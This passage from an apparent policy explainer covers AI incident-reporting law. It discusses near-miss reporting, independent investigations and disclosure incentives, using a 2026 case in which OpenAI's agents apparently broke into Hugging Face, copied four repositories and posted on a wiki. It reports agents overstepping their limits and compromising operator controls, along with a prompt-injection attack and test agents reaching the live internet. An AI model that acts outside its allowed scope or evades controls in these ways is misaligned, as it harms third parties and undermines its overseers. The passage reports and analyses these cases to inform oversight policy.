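The state laws may not last either. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with its own rules on incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. It also warns that if a court struck down the bill's transparency rules, the part that overrides the state laws could survive, which would leave neither the federal transparency rules nor the state laws in force.

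### The rules applied to Hugging Face

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The harm in this incident, four copied code repositories, was far smaller. New York's law was not yet in force.

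OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. EU law is less clear than the table suggests, because the AI Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, and a model is only one part of a system. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that courts should read the definition in light of the law's purpose, which would extend it to models. The Next Web points out a different difficulty with the wiki, which is that thousands of posts on a dormant website do not clearly amount to either a cybersecurity breach or a serious harm.

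Data-protection law would have helped only if the agents had reached personal data. Even then, Hugging Face would normally have had the main duty to report, because it was responsible for the data on its servers. The law fits the 53 uploads of users' images better, because OpenAI held those images itself and a recognisable face is personal data.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day, so none of these deadlines would have made it disclose this sooner. The missed opportunity was the alert of 27 June, but no rule in the table clearly required a report then, because nobody outside the company had yet been harmed.

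### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven proposals on 18 September 2026. The first is to make companies report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation has long collected such reports. Under a near-miss rule with New York's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the alert of 27 June by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, while the attack was under way.

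A government office that received such a report might not have understood it or reacted in time. The duty to report could still have helped, because somebody senior would probably have had to approve the report, and the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI did not know what the responders had found. But a near-miss rule needs a limit, because officials would receive far more reports than they could read if companies had to report every connection a sandbox blocked.

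GovAI also wants the rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents happened. The American government has moved partly in this direction with voluntary guidance that NIST and two security agencies issued on 16 October. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines near misses as well as "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should share both with the government, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

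The guidance treats an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker asked for it. An attack like EchoLeak would therefore not count as a control incident, though it might be an ordinary security incident. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and the TechRadar article criticises it for offering little to the organisations those agents attack.

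Another proposal is to have independent investigators examine serious cases. The three outside researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face incident had only a few days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the terms. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access, so they have a reason not to offend it. The three reviewers still corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked, which suggests that even limited access is useful. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no power to regulate, so companies might speak to it more freely.

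GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. On the wiki, about half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen those names, and the other accounts lacked that clue. GovAI's remaining proposals are to specify which data developers must preserve, test legal protection for companies that report early, and require repair plans, with checks that companies carry them out and share what they learn.

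### Whether penalties discourage reporting

The case for legal protection rests on the worry that strict rules could make companies hide problems. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school calls this "the worst scenario" in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI failures to faulty products, which a manufacturer often discovers before anyone else can. He thinks companies need both a reason to come forward and a credible threat of punishment if they don't.

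Suppose a company discovers a failure that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding, and reporting it would cost the company $1 million in fines and lost business. If the company cares only about money, it will stay silent unless being found out would cost it more than $10 million. Lawmakers can encourage reporting by reducing its cost or raising the penalty for concealment. Outsiders who look for failures also help, because if the chance of discovery rises to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $2 million.

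Fear of legal penalties does not fully explain OpenAI's silence about the wiki. According to Nolan, no American law required the company to disclose it, so disclosure would not have meant admitting a failure to report. But two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face one, and it had refused to answer. Disclosing the wiki would at least have brought more questions. Legal protection cannot prevent those questions, so a voluntary system will probably continue to miss embarrassing cases.

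A law could also protect early reports without excusing the harm itself, by waiving the fine for a late or incomplete report while leaving victims free to sue. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, which would make it less important that any single company comes forward.

### Whether lessons reach other companies

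Lessons spread easily when the flaw is in shared software. OpenAI's patch for redis-py was available to everyone who used the library, and MathLive's new setting could protect websites unrelated to ChatGPT. Published research also spreads, although operators may be slow to act on it, as they were with prompt injection.

Failures in a company's private test environment are harder to learn from. Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the agreement covers only national security and public safety, and that details of how it is used are unclear. A mix-up of customers' chat histories would probably fall outside the agreement.

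An agent that reaches the internet during a cyber test would seem to fall within the agreement, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic had such a failure. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company had warned the other, because neither the agreement nor the reporting laws require them to publish what they share.
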